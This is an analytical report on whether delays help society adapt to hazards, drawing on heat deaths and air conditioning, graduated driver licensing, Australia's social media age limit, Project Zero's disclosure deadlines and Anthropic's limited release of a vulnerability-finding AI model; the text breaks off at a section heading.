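The number θ is roughly the percentage by which deaths in a month rise when a very hot day replaces a mild one. A day averaging above 90°F (32°C) typically reaches 106°F (41°C) in the afternoon. The equation compares, for example, an unusually hot July in Illinois with other Julys in Illinois, after removing nationwide changes in deaths that month. Since the weather varies more or less at random from year to year, the effects of better medicine or rising incomes are unlikely to be mistaken for the effect of heat.

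| Average temperature of the day | Rise in the month's deaths, 1931–59 | Rise in the month's deaths, 1960–2004 | Fall in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90°F | 2.16% | 0.34% | 84% |
| 80–89°F | 0.37% | 0.12% | 68% |
| Below 40°F | 0.53% | 0.34% | 36% |

Barreca and colleagues estimate that the risk of dying from a day above 80°F (27°C) fell by about 75% over the century, nearly all of it after 1960. Hot days killed about 5,900 Americans a year between 1960 and 2004, and would have killed about 20,000 a year if they had stayed as dangerous as they were before 1960. The risk from cold days fell less, which suggests that better general health was not the main reason.

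This comes close to measuring adaptation itself, because Bernardi and colleagues' definition requires the technology and its use to stay the same, and a 95-degree day was physically the same hazard in 1935 as in 1995. Cars and AI models, by contrast, change over time. Thermometers also measure exposure independently of the people at risk, unlike surveys of time spent online. The average resident of the Southwest had 3 days a year above 90°F before 1960 and 14 afterwards, with about two-thirds of the increase due to people moving to hotter places. Counting deaths per hot day, rather than total deaths, keeps this extra exposure separate from adaptation.

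The design also allows a check for displacement, since heat may kill people who would have died within weeks anyway. Barreca and colleagues counted deaths in the month of the hot day and the month after, then extended the period to a year. For days between 80 and 89°F, the extra deaths were no longer distinguishable from zero after six months, which suggests that most of the victims had little time left. Days above 90°F still raised deaths by about 1% of a month's total after a year.

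To find out why heat became less deadly, Barreca and colleagues added the share of homes with air conditioning to the equation and let θ vary with it. The share rose from 12% in 1960 to 55% in 1980, and to an estimated 87% in 2004. Each ten-point rise reduced the effect of a very hot day by about a tenth of its pre-1960 size, which is enough to explain essentially the whole fall. People bought air conditioning largely for comfort, but it probably saved more lives than anything a government had planned. Doctors per person and electricity in the home, which a readiness score might well have included, did not reduce heat deaths.

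The evidence that deaths on hot days fell is stronger than the evidence that air conditioning caused the fall. States did not get air conditioners at random, and other changes that spread at the same time may explain some of the fall. Several checks make that less likely. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on days below 80°F, or to how heat affected deaths from car accidents and infectious diseases, but it reduced deaths from heart and lung disease on hot days. It also protected people over 65 more than younger adults. But much of the improvement on days between 80 and 89°F came before air conditioning was common. Air conditioning also raised household electricity use by about 11%, and where power comes from coal or gas, that adds to the warming that makes hot days more frequent.

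The method needs a hazard that recurs often and stays the same. Hot days come every summer, so there were enough of them to estimate an effect for each decade. A severe pandemic may come only once in a generation, and each one is different. For some AI risks, researchers could create a fixed hazard. A government could send the same unpublished set of AI-written phishing emails to a random sample of employees every year and record how many hand over a password. A falling share would indicate adaptation to emails of that quality. To keep up with better models, the government would have to add a new set each year while still sending the old ones.

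## Graduated driving licences: a delay measured over two decades

American teenagers have thousands of fatal crashes a year, so researchers can measure the effect of a deliberate delay, whereas severe pandemics are too rare to test a readiness score properly. Graduated driver licensing postpones a new driver's full rights. A teenager first drives only with an adult in the car, then alone but with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally without restrictions. According to *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes*, a 2011 news release from the US National Institutes of Health, every state adopted such a programme between 1996 and 2011. In nearly all of them, people who get their first licence at 18 or later are exempt.

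Per mile driven, 16-year-olds have fatal crashes two and a half times as often as 18- and 19-year-olds, and driving late at night or with teenage passengers adds to the danger. Graduated licensing lets beginners practise in safer conditions while they are least skilled. It also delays some teenagers' solo driving by months. Both effects reduce crashes at 16, but only the improvement in driving would still reduce them at 18.

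### The national study

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall published a national evaluation in 2011 in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. They used the federal record of fatal crashes to count the drivers of each age from 16 to 19 involved in each state and quarter from 1986 to 2007, including drivers who survived. This gave 4,488 state-quarters for each age. They called a programme strong if it limited both night driving and passengers, and weak if it limited only one.

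Because 43 states adopted programmes of varying strength at different times during those years, the researchers could compare each state with its own past and with states that had not yet adopted one. They adjusted for each state's long-term trend, seasons, unemployment and fuel use, and for new laws on speed, seat belts and alcohol. They also adjusted for adults' fatal crashes in the same state and quarter, which the programmes hardly affect. They calculated crash rates per teenager rather than per licensed driver, because a programme that stops a 16-year-old from getting a licence also prevents that person's crashes.

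Before the adjustments, the yearly rate for all teenagers aged 16 to 19 was 47.2 drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 where no programme existed and 29.7 under strong programmes, a difference of 37%. The adjustments reduced the difference to 3%. The abstract, which the State of Connecticut (2011) reprinted on its website, gives a range from an 8% fall to a 3% rise, so the true effect may be zero. Teenagers' fatal crashes were also falling for other reasons. Shults, Olsen and Williams (2015), in *Driving Among High School Students*, suggest safer vehicles, later licensing and less driving as possible causes alongside the programmes.

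The average is near zero, but the changes at particular ages are large. The table below follows 100,000 teenagers from their 16th to their 20th birthday. The first column of figures is the raw rate in states with none of the programme's main elements, and the second is the researchers' adjusted estimate of how a strong programme changed it. Multiplying them gives the third column, and the last compares the running totals.

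| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes, no programme | Change under a strong programme | Drivers in fatal crashes, strong programme | Total reduction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.3 | −26% | 27.6 | 26% |
| 17 | 45.4 | −9% | 41.3 | 17% |
| 18 | 54.4 | +12% | 60.9 | 5% |
| 19 | 51.5 | +5% | 54.1 | 2% |

Fatal crashes fall by 17% if the count stops at the 18th birthday, but most of that reduction disappears when the count includes the next two years of age. A 12% rise at 18 can cancel much of a 26% fall at 16 because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes to begin with. Only the changes at 16 and 18 were statistically significant.

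Masten's doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), which includes the manuscript submitted to *JAMA*, also estimates totals for strong and weak programmes combined. Between 1996 and 2007 the programmes were associated with 1,780 fewer drivers in fatal crashes at 16 and 17 and 1,343 more at 18 and 19. So three-quarters of the reduction at the younger ages was a postponement. The net reduction of 437 is about 1% of all the teenage drivers in fatal crashes under the programmes. Postponement still has value, since a person who dies at 18 has lived two years longer than one who dies at 16.

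Marshall insisted that the programmes work, and in the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011) he argued that states were missing a chance to save older teenagers as well. Foss pointed out that strong programmes had prevented many more crashes among 16-year-olds than weak ones had, without a matching increase in crashes among 18-year-olds.

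### Is the rise at 18 real?

Many evaluations could not have found a rise at 18 because they looked only at younger drivers. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) found that 15- to 17-year-olds had 30% fewer fatal crashes under laws rated good than under laws rated poor. Public Health Law Research's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* summarises a review of 34 studies that found a median fall of 15.5% in 16-year-olds' crash rates. These results may well be right, but they don't measure what happened once the drivers turned 18.

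Other researchers did look at older teenagers and found no rise in deaths. In *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*, Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey (2005) compared states from 1992 to 2002. They estimated that the programmes cut deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds by at least 5.6%, and found no sign of extra deaths once teenagers had full licences. But their data ended only six years after the first programme began, so it included few drivers who had gone through a programme and then reached 18 or 19. In *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, Gregory Gilpin estimated the effect of each rule separately and found that the effects faded with age and were negligible after 17.

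Part of the disagreement is about method. McCartt and colleagues objected to adjusting for each state's own trend, because tougher licensing rules may have caused a falling trend, and in that case removing the trend would remove the effect. Masten replies that the data include ten years before the first programme, so the trend lines are based largely on years when no programme existed. This answers the objection well for states that adopted a programme late in the study or not at all, but less well for the earliest adopters, which had programmes for about half of the 22 years. A straight trend line may also fit badly over so long a period.

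If the rates at 18 and 19 had not changed, the reduction over all four years in the table would be 7% instead of 2%. On either side of the dispute, the reduction is far smaller than the 26% for 16-year-olds.

### Less driving, less practice, or waiting for 18

The fall in deaths at age 16 probably comes more from less driving than from better driving. Gilpin found that the most effective rule was a minimum age of 16½ or more for driving alone, which cut the number of licensed teenagers by 34.9% and deaths by 14.0%. If both figures describe the same age group, deaths per licensed teenager rose by about a third. The most likely reason is that the teenagers who still got a licence were the ones who drove most. By Bernardi and colleagues' definition, a fall in deaths caused by less use is not adaptation.

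Masten and colleagues suggest that a lack of practice could explain the rise at 18. In *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011), the journal's press summary, they call supervised driving "co-driving". An adult in the passenger seat helps a beginner learn to handle the car and read the road, but the beginner does not learn what it is like to be solely responsible. The programmes postpone driving alone by at least six months, so teenagers reach 18 with less experience of it.

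They also raise the possibility that some teenagers wait until 18, when the rules no longer apply, and then start with no preparation. Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014), in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults*, surveyed 1,039 Americans aged 18 to 20 and found little support for this. Only 54% had got a licence before 18, but the others mostly cited the lack of a car, the cost, or being able to get around without driving. Fewer than one in four of them called the special rules for young drivers an important reason. If those people had been avoiding the rules, they would have had a reason to get a licence soon after turning 18, but they were no quicker than the rest (32% had one by 19, compared with 30%).

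Household income made a bigger difference. In households earning under $20,000 a year, 25% had a licence before 18, compared with 79% in households earning $100,000 or more. So even if few teenagers delay getting a licence to avoid the rules, many poorer ones start driving without the protection the rules were meant to give.

It is harder to establish whether teenagers used the delay to learn. If they did, rules that require more supervised practice should reduce crashes, but Masten found no reliable benefit from requiring a set number of hours, and Gilpin found 6.9% more deaths where states required them. Parents may ignore the requirement, since nobody checks how many hours a family drives. The length of the supervised stage mattered more. In Masten's estimates, a minimum of 9 to 12 months was associated with 26% fewer drivers in fatal crashes at 16, 17% fewer at 17 and 15% fewer at 18,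 though the figure for 18 could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that teenagers used some of the delay to learn, because the benefit outlasted the supervised stage.

### New Jersey's answer

New Jersey applies its rules to all new drivers under 21, so teenagers cannot avoid them by waiting until 18. New drivers can get a learner's permit at 16 and must hold it for 180 days. From 17 they can drive alone, but for at least a year they may not drive between 11pm and 5am, use a phone at the wheel or, without a parent in the car, carry more than one passenger. After the state introduced this system in 2001, the crash rate fell by 16% among 17-year-olds and by 10% among 18-year-olds, relative to drivers aged 25 to 59. Fatal crashes among 18-year-olds fell by 4%, which could be chance. New Jersey showed no sign of the national rise, but a before-and-after comparison in one state is weaker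 evidence than a comparison of fifty states.

New Jersey's records also show directly the effect of waiting a year to drive alone. *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014) linked licences to police crash reports for 410,230 people who began driving alone between the ages of 17 and 20. Their monthly rates add up to the following numbers of crashes of all kinds per 10,000 drivers.

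| | First year of driving alone | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed in the month of their 17th birthday | 2,146 | 1,302 |
| Licensed at 18 | 2,058 | 1,468 |

The group that started at 18 avoided the 2,146 crashes that early starters had at 17. But the late starters had 2,058 crashes in the following year, so being a year older helped beginners surprisingly little. The early starters had 1,302 crashes that year, 756 fewer. About a third of the avoided crashes thus came back within a year, and more would have followed, because the late starters were still less experienced.

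These figures are rough. Late starters are poorer on average, and other research links low income to a higher risk of crashing. Curry and colleagues also could not tell who had left the state, so early starters who went away to college appear in the records as safe drivers.

Crashes also rose when the restrictions ended. Drivers in New Jersey must apply for a full licence after the restricted year, and many put it off. Those who switched in the 13th month had 24% more crashes that month than those who kept the restricted licence, and those who switched in the 18th month had 81% more. People may apply when they are about to drive more, for example because of a new job with late shifts. But each group's crash rate jumped only in the month of the switch, so the restrictions, or the reduced driving that came with them, had probably been holding crashes down.

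Evidence from Ohio, where beginners aged 18 or over are exempt from the restrictions and compulsory training, supports extending the rules to them. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) followed 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 and found the highest crash rates among those licensed at 18, in the first two months and over the first year. In New Jersey, 18-year-old beginners had fewer crashes in their first month than those who had just turned 17. But the states differ in many other ways. After its own two-state study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017), a research charity, concluded that nobody could yet say what extending the rules to older beginners would achieve.

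Results from abroad suggest that harm does not always return when a restriction ends. Italy barred new drivers from powerful cars for one year, and Balia, Brau and Nieddu found in *Depowering Risk* that the reduction in accidents lasted beyond that year. In 2007, Queensland, Australia, strengthened its rules for people who apply before the age of 25 and began requiring 100 hours of supervised driving. Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) found in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* that new drivers had fewer single-vehicle crashes after the change.

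### What made the delay measurable

Researchers could judge this delay because they had three things that most pauses lack. Officials recorded deaths in the same way in every state, and the records went back ten years before the first programme. States adopted the rules at different times, so there was always a group of similar teenagers without them. If every state had acted in 1996, it would have been hard to separate the raw 37% difference from the general improvement in road safety. Masten and colleagues also kept counting for two years after the rules stopped applying, which is the only way to test whether the delay reduced harm or only postponed it.

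Researchers still lack good data on how many teenagers drive and how far. They have stopped using the federal counts of licensed teenagers, which are too unreliable, and nobody has yearly mileage by age for each state. Without those figures, no one can be sure whether 18-year-olds crashed more because more of them were beginners or because each had practised less. The answer matters for policy because extending the rules past 18 would help beginners who skipped the programme, whereas drivers short of practice would need more driving alone in safe conditions before 18. The states could have settled the question by keeping accurate licence records from the start.

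## Australia's minimum age for social media accounts

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect nationwide on 10 December 2025, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it, as they could when American states adopted graduated driver licensing at different times. The government presents the law as a delay. Anika Wells, the Minister for Communications, said it would give children a "three-year reprieve from predatory algorithms" and other harmful features. The three years run from 13, the minimum age most platforms already set, to 16.

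The case for the law depends on whether platforms now act differently, whether children start using social media later or use it less, and whether they are better off as a result. By late 2026 there was good evidence about platforms, some about use and almost none about wellbeing.

### What platforms have to do

The law applies to services with a "sole or significant purpose" of enabling online social interaction, in the words of the Minister for Communications. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, considers ten services to be covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Other companies must judge whether their service meets the definition, and only a court can settle a disagreement.

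Covered platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The law lets them choose the method, but eSafety does not accept a typed-in birthday alone and expects several kinds of check, such as estimating age from a photo or from behaviour. A single under-16 account is not a breach, because the duty concerns "systems and processes, not individual accounts", according to eSafety (quoted by AEI). Children and parents face no penalty, and under-16s may still see whatever a platform shows to people without an account.

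The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). In June 2026 the government announced it would double this to A$99 million and let eSafety demand more evidence from companies (AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026)). InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the new maximum as A$109.2 million. The law sets fines in penalty units, so the difference probably reflects a rise in the unit's value. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave A$49.5 million in November, which may be the limit for earlier breaches.

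eSafety had not yet tried to impose a fine by late October. In March it reported significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). In October Wells said that the regulator was preparing a Federal Court case against those five services, but it had filed nothing at that point, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*. The law itself is also in court. In early November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges, one from Reddit and one from a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project.

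### Accounts closed and accounts kept

Platforms had closed about 5 million accounts by March 2026 (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*). That total is a poor measure of how many children lost access. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, a study protocol, estimated that closures would affect about 1.2 million young people. In eSafety's survey, only about a third of children who had held an account said that a platform had closed one. If a third of the 1.2 million lost accounts, platforms closed about twelve for each of them, so most of the 5 million were probably dormant, duplicates or soon replaced.

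The survey in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is a better guide. The regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, in November and December 2025, before the law took effect. It surveyed about 1,000 of the children again in March and April 2026 and analysed the 803 who were still under 16. The table shows the percentage who had an account on each main platform, and the percentage who had used it in the previous four weeks with or without an account.

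| | Account, late 2025 | Account, spring 2026 | Used, late 2025 | Used, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2 | 23.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Snapchat | 28.6 | 23.3 | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| TikTok | 28.2 | 21.7 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Instagram | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Facebook | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Any of the ten | 52.4 | 42.1 | 85.9 | 81.5 |

The share of children with an account fell by a fifth, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The falls on Instagram and Facebook were too small to rule out chance. About seven in ten children who had an account before the law still had one three months later, and 5% of all children had an account they had not had before.

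Half of those who still held an account (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common reason was that the account listed an age of 16 or over (37.1%), and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. eSafety concludes that the platforms are mainly at fault. It has an interest in that conclusion because it is preparing to sue five of them, but outside academics helped design the study and reviewed the report. Stanciuc reports that Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts and wants phone operating systems or app stores to check ages once for every app.

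### Use with and without an account

Use fell much less than account ownership did. Of the 13% of children who lost all their accounts, about three-quarters kept using the same platforms without an account. Only 3% of all children had lost all their accounts and stopped using the restricted platforms. The share of children using social media at least daily stayed at about three in five.

More than eight in ten children still used social media, as was widely reported, but not all of them necessarily got around the restrictions. Nearly three-quarters had used YouTube, which children are allowed to watch without an account. The TikTok figures are more informative, because account ownership fell by 6.5 percentage points while use fell by only 1.2.

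Some activity seems to have moved elsewhere. The share of children using messaging apps daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more children used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted. The season may explain part of the change, because Australian schools break up for the summer in December and the follow-up took place during the school year. The next large survey, scheduled for November and December 2026, will allow a comparison at the same time of year.

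Parents also seem to know less about their children's social media use. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Either more children are hiding their use or more parents assume that the law has stopped it. In both cases, children who go online may get less help from adults.

Beliefs changed more than behaviour. The share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. This drop could matter later, because the experiment with college students and TikTok suggested that many people use a platform mainly because others do.

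### Looking for a comparison group

The law took effect everywhere at once and left no unaffected group for comparison, so eSafety compares the same children before and after. But the children were about four months older at the follow-up, and older children use social media more. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reports that before the law, 51% of the youngest group (aged 12 to 13 at follow-up) and 78% of the next group (14 to 15) used social media every day. The two groups' average ages were less than two years apart, so daily use would normally rise by about 5 points in four months. If the measured figure did not change, the law may still have slightly reduced use.

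Barnes and colleagues surveyed 436 adolescents shortly before the law began and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Using a method called regression discontinuity, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who are similar except that the law applies only to the younger group. If the law reduces use, use should jump suddenly at the 16th birthday.

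The researchers estimated a gap in daily use of 5 percentage points at the age-16 threshold, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83 points, which includes almost any possible effect. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 to be included in that estimate. The researchers had planned the study assuming the law would halve daily use, from 90% to 45%, so it was unlikely to detect a modest change and cannot show that the law failed.

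The design has another problem that a larger sample would not solve. Barnes and colleagues sorted teenagers by their age at the follow-up, so the older group included some who had turned 16 since December and had been under the restrictions for part of that time. If birthdays were evenly spread, these teenagers made up about two-fifths of the older group used to calculate daily use. The method also misses any effect that the two age groups share. If a 16-year-old uses Instagram less because younger friends have left, the gap at 16 shrinks even though the law is working.

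A cruder comparison of the same data suggests that the law may have had an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 to 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. Difference-in-differences, the method used to study the CARD Act, would estimate that the law reduced daily use by 18 percentage points. But the older group had only about 100 people, and nobody has shown that daily use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. The families were also volunteers, two-thirds of them from New South Wales.

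eSafety's two-year study will add phone-tracking data and government records. It also plans to compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them, but these groups probably differ in other ways. For example, a child who gave a true birthday is easier for a platform to find. Other countries may eventually supply a better comparison. Britain announced plans for a similar restriction in June 2026, and the French National Assembly has passed a bill with a limit of 15. If countries act in different years, the later ones can serve as a control group, though countries differ more than American states do.

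### Wellbeing and the age of first use

eSafety found little or no change in children's wellbeing at three months, and 65.4% of children said that the restrictions had not affected them. This says nothing about whether social media harms children, because so few had stopped using it. In the experiments that paid people to quit, the largest average gain was about 0.11 standard deviations, among young women leaving Instagram. If the 3% of children who lost their accounts and stopped had each gained that much, average wellbeing would have risen by 0.003. The smallest change of any kind that eSafety reported as significant was 0.09.

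As with graduated licensing, the harder question is whether a delay until 16 has benefits that last beyond 16. The study will end too early to answer it for most of the children. The final survey is due in late 2027, when only children who were at least 14 at the start will have turned 16. Nobody who was kept off social media from 13 to 16 will turn 16 until late 2028.

Research on the age at which children start using social media offers indirect evidence. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026), a news release from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), reports findings that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much for mental health as restricting access. Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media* summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study in which Australian teenagers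 who had started younger tended to report more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

Such a correlation has several possible explanations. Unhappy children may go online earlier, or parents who allow an early start may differ in other ways. Even if social media is the cause, starting age is hard to separate from length of use. A 15-year-old who started at 10 has used it for five years, while one who started at 13 has used it for two. If younger children are more easily harmed, a later start could protect them permanently. If harm builds up with each year of use, late starters would be better off at 16 but could be harmed just as much by their twenties. Separating these explanations requires comparing people of different ages who have used social media for the same number of years.

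### The comparison with drinking

After eSafety published its survey, the government compared the law to minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). Many teenagers drink underage, but few people think this makes the age limit pointless.

Research on drinking supports part of this argument. In 2009 the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared Americans just under and just over the drinking age of 21, the same method that Barnes and colleagues used at 16. People drank on about 21% more days once they reached the drinking age, and deaths rose by 9%. The limit therefore saved lives even though many people under 21 drank. Nobody has shown similar effects of Australia's law on social media use or on harm, and researchers still dispute how much social media harms teenagers.

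Enforcement also differs, because a shop can ask for identification at every sale, whereas an account opened with a false birthday keeps working until the platform finds it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, concluded from the Barnes study that "a simple ban is ineffective". Stricter checks might work better. Barnes and colleagues cite a fall of 30% to 50% in visits to pornographic websites after Britain required age checks, but VPN subscriptions surged at the same time, so some visitors had probably only disguised their location.

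Opponents also object to the law on grounds that don't apply to alcohol. The Digital Freedom Project argues that the law restricts young people's political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects. Renee Jones, whose teenage son was originally a plaintiff in the Digital Freedom Project's case, told reporters that she feared the dangers of social media but that the ban would leave young people not knowing how to deal with them. Her objection resembles the one about learner drivers who reach 18 without enough practice. But the law has no supervised stage between having no account and having a full one, so any practice before 16 depends on parents, who now know less about what their children do online.

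## Head starts for software defenders: Project Zero and Project Glasswing

Someone who finds a security flaw in software usually tells the software's maker privately and waits before publishing the details, so the maker can release a repair, called a patch, before criminals learn of the flaw. These delays last weeks or months, while Australia's law delays children's use of a product by three years. Google has recorded the outcome of more than 2,000 of these software delays.

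### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it sends the maker a technical description and a deadline for fixing it. If users can get a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, unless the maker commits to releasing a fix within another 14 days. The deadline drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

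According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers let software makers set the timetable for fixes for more than a decade before adopting a deadline. Many fixes took over six months, and some never arrived. Attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own, so a slow repair leaves users exposed even if the finder keeps quiet. With a deadline, everyone also knows in advance what will end the silence, an exit test that arXiv's limit on submissions lacks.

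By July 2025 the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a fix, so by its own count makers fixed 95.5% in time, including those fixed during the 14-day extension. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the team introduced the extension in February 2015, makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the extension. The count excludes flaws that makers refused to fix, such as 14 of the 376 reported between 2019 and 2021.

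Ryan Schoen, of Project Zero, reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. His yearly figures begin in 2019, when the average was 67 days, so they show a fall of only 15 days. Much of that fall came from a group of about forty companies and projects whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Had that group stayed at 63, the overall average for 2021 would have been 60 days. Schoen notes that the change may only reflect the team examining different products. Apple's and Microsoft's averages each fell by 7 to 9 days, while Google's rose from 49 to 53.

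Nobody knows how quickly makers would have worked without the deadline. Project Zero reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but other pressures on those companies were growing too. Schoen suspects that makers handle his team's reports faster than most because of the threat of publication, and Google acknowledges that some makers have put these reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. If so, part of the improvement came from making other people's reports wait longer. Average fix times for all reports would show whether makers got faster overall, but few makers publish them.

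### From a patch to a repaired device

For 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects, whose code anyone can read, developers took an average of 9 days to write a fix and put it in the public code, then another 37 days to release a version containing it. Attackers could therefore have read the fix and worked out the flaw during about four-fifths of the delay. The gap between public fix and release was longest for WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, at 61 days. Firefox's developers shorten this gap by holding back security fixes until a release is near.

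Project Zero's deadline countdown stops when the maker releases a fix, but many makers supply other companies rather than users. If a chip company repairs a driver, phone makers still have to include the new driver in their own updates, and owners have to install them. Tim Willis, also of Project Zero, calls the delay before those companies adopt the fix the "upstream patch gap". Since 2025 the team has tried to shorten it by announcing, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires. The announcements leave out technical details, but a phone maker can use them to ask its supplier for the fix.

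The 95.5% therefore measures how often makers met a deadline. Project Zero publishes no figure for how many devices received the fix or how many attacks it prevented.

### How long restrictions can hold

Project Zero keeps individual flaws secret, while an AI company can hold back a tool that finds thousands of them. The defenders' head start then depends on how soon someone else builds or copies the tool. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

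Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the buffer always ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A government can track who is building the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous computing centres, but to stop anyone from having a model good enough to attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until officials had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land.

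Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of a capability for a limited time, or researchers can forecast it earlier so preparation starts sooner. She disagrees with people who say neither matters much because defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with an older one. She thinks this works only in some cases, since new software still has to reach the hospital or power company that needs it. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI improves very fast or if the defences are hard to build.

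*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, turns a similar argument into an economic model. Each potential user weighs a capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more people find the capability worth having, and keeping it from the wrong people takes more work, until the authorities can no longer sustain it.

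For illustration, suppose that acquiring a capability costs $100 million at first and that the cost falls to a tenth every two years, roughly the rate for models of GPT-3's ability. A group willing to spend $1 million can afford it after four years. If an export control multiplies the cost by *k*, the extra delay is

delay = 2 years × log₁₀(*k*)

Doubling the cost gives a delay of about seven months, and raising it tenfold gives two years. The delay doesn't grow with the starting cost, and each further delay requires multiplying the cost again. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to watch rises. He also advises using the delay to guard the other things an attacker needs, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common. The model explains why a restriction loses its effect over time, but forecasting this for any real capability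 would require data on its costs and on who wants it.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

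Anthropic expected other companies to reach this level soon, and wanted defenders to use the model first. Project Glasswing gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. This is a kind of exit test, but Anthropic did not say how reliable the safeguards would have to be.

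The partners mostly searched their own code and kept the details private. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, many of them run by volunteers, and publishes a running count. The process has several stages:

1. The model produces a candidate, which is a suspected flaw that nobody has checked.
2. An outside security firm tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
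3. The firm or Anthropic reports confirmed flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after the project. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports instead.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch.

The table compares counts of flaws in May and November. For May, the numbers checked and confirmed come from SecurityWeek, and the numbers reported and patched come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which copied them to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic (2026)). The last row comes from a separate public ledger of individual flaws, which VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed since the ledger launched.

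| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 217 |

The report totals include those that skipped the check, which numbered 1,129 in May and 3,225 in November. In early September there were 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had checked about 6,000, and called human checking the bottleneck.

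By November, firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but these had led to only 1,862 reports to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or had already been reported, but Anthropic says that many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

### Why so few patches?

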